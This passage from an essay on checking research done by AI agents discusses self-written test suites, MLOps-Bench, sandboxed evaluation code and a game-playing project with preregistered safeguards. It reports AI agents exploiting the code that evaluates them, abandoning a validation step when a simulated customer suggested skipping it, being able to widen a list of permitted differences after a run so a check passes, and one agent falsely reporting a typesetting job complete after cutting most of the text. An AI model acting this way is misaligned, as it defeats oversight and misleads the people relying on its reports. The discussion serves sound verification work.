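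### Who writes the checks

Srivastava and colleagues let each model write its own test suite and use it to improve the agent it was building. The agent scored at least 99% on these tests in 86 of 132 cases, including 26 on the first attempt. The suites had a median of only 7.5 test cases, and passing eight out of eight is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

A model's own tests may show whether a change helped while greatly exaggerating how much. Among 13 agents that Claude Opus 4.8 built, the internal and hidden test scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. But the internal score rose by an average of 16.9 points and the hidden score by only 3.2.

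The models also gave up checks too easily. In one part of the trial, a simulated customer suggested skipping the evaluation, and the model failed to protect the validation step in all six cases that the researchers could score.

A second agent could write the checks instead, if agents are good enough at this kind of engineering. Tran, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *MLOps-Bench*, built 212 tasks from 31 public machine learning repositories and used 187 of the tasks to compare six agents. In the data pipeline tasks, agents must add features such as validation rules, correct splits or a record of where data came from. In the monitoring tasks, they must add drift checks, alert limits or summaries of a running model's quality. Hidden tests then check that the new function works and that the existing ones still do.

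The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 31.2% of the tasks and passed 68.7% of the tests. The test pass rate overstates what it achieved, because 57% of the tests cover behaviour that already worked before the agent changed anything. The coding agents did best on monitoring and on tasks that span the whole pipeline, while several agents struggled with feature engineering and serving. Newer models have since replaced those in the trial, so current agents may do better.

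The type of failure matters more here than the exact score. In 57% of the tasks that Codex failed, its code did the wrong thing, and another 21% had import errors, which usually stop a program. For each task, Tran and colleagues wrote a plausible faulty solution for the tests to reject. Their examples include monitoring without alarm limits and a release check that can never fail. A suite with such a check looks complete but passes everything. Running it once on deliberately faulty input would expose the problem.

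Some agents have exploited the code that evaluates them, so the people in charge should keep it out of the agents' reach. Zhou uses an operating-system sandbox to hide the checks' code from the agents. The agents cannot change the trusted version of the toolkit, and a person decides which new tools to add to it. Queen and colleagues started each audit of an agent's claims in a fresh, read-only environment without network access.

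In the invented experiment, comparing the two evaluation configurations can satisfy all four premises. The new method's configuration is the reference, the token limit is written in both files, and only a few settings should differ. But if the agent writes the list of permitted differences after the run, it can include the token limit, and the check will pass.

### A project that used these checks

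Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a script, which they call the teacher. They wanted to know how much of the model's lower accuracy came from late decisions and how much from bad ones. AI agents proposed and criticised experiment designs, wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, launched runs and drafted analyses. Four safeguards stood between this work and the published results:

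- The researchers wrote a preregistration of every experiment, which stated in advance the numerical criteria for success. They then computed a checksum of the text, also called a hash.
- They ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls, cases with and without the effect it should find, before it processed the real results.
- A script produced every number in the paper from the logged games, and an automatic gate checked each number against those logs.
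- The researchers reviewed each design and result.

A hash can show that nobody has altered the plan since it was hashed, but not when the plan was written. Showing that the plan came before the experiment requires somebody else to receive the hash before the experiment starts.

Shin and colleagues report two errors that their checks caught. The first was in measuring how often the model chose the same action as the teacher. A pilot on two games found 69.7% agreement, but it included decisions made after the ammunition had run out, when the choice to fire no longer affected accuracy. The corrected analysis of 60 games found 88.8%. In the second case, a word count revealed that an agent assigned to typeset the paper had cut the text from 7,545 words to about 1,100, though the agent had reported that the job was complete.

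The researchers' own criteria also limited what they could claim. Retraining improved the model, but a gap of more than two points remained between its decisions and the teacher's, so the researchers had to call the result a partial success.

A third fault shows most clearly why it matters what a test compares results with. To test different models under identical delays, the researchers wrote a program to replay recorded games. Its self-test compared it with another program that handled delayed actions the same way, so the test passed. The preregistered check compared the replays with the original recordings, and none of the 150 games matched. Accuracy was about 99% for all three players in the replays, compared with 81% to 88% in the recordings. The program also counted more kills than shots in 124 games.

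Because the check failed, the researchers did not use these results as evidence about real-time play. They later found that the game updated its clock only when a player acted, and wrote a new program, which narrowly failed two more checks before passing a third. After each failure, they had changed the rule for matching the end of a game, so the final pass is somewhat weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. But they published every attempt, and all the games in the last check also met the previous rule.

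The project shows that a small team can run such a suite on work by AI agents and that the suite finds real faults. The share of errors it catches is unknown, because nobody knows how many remain. The researchers also read the work themselves, so the results are not due to the automatic checks alone.

### The case for and against transfer

Supporters of transfer can point to checks that compare two things that should agree within the same project, such as the plan and the completed runs, two configurations, or a number in the paper and its source file. These checks easily meet all four premises. The reference comes from the agent's own files, an exact mismatch is rarely a false alarm, and a separate program can run the comparison. The checks also address some of the most common known faults of research agents, since mismatches between the paper, the code and the logs dominated the failures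 in *Into the Unknown*.

Agents may also provide some of the repetition that a one-off experiment lacks. An organisation whose agents run hundreds of similar experiments can record which alarms were correct and adjust its thresholds, as a production team does with past batches. Agents can also do much of the work of investigating alarms, so a false alarm that would take a person an afternoon may take an agent one extra run.

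The main argument against using production checks on research by AI agents is that a flawed experiment can still be internally consistent. An agent's plan, code, logs and paper can all agree even if the agent tests the wrong hypothesis, uses an unsuitable measure or makes the same mistake for both methods being compared. A published experiment has no users or revenue, so there may be no outside result to contradict it, and making the checks' thresholds stricter would not provide one.

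A suite also changes which faults remain. Suppose that 10 of 100 experiments have a fault the suite can detect, another 10 have a fault it cannot, and the agent revises its work until every check passes. If all the repairs are genuine, the number of faulty experiments falls from 20 to 10. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 10 pass every check, so running the same suite again will not find their faults. Finding them would require a check with a different reference, such as an independent replication or a reader who knows the field.
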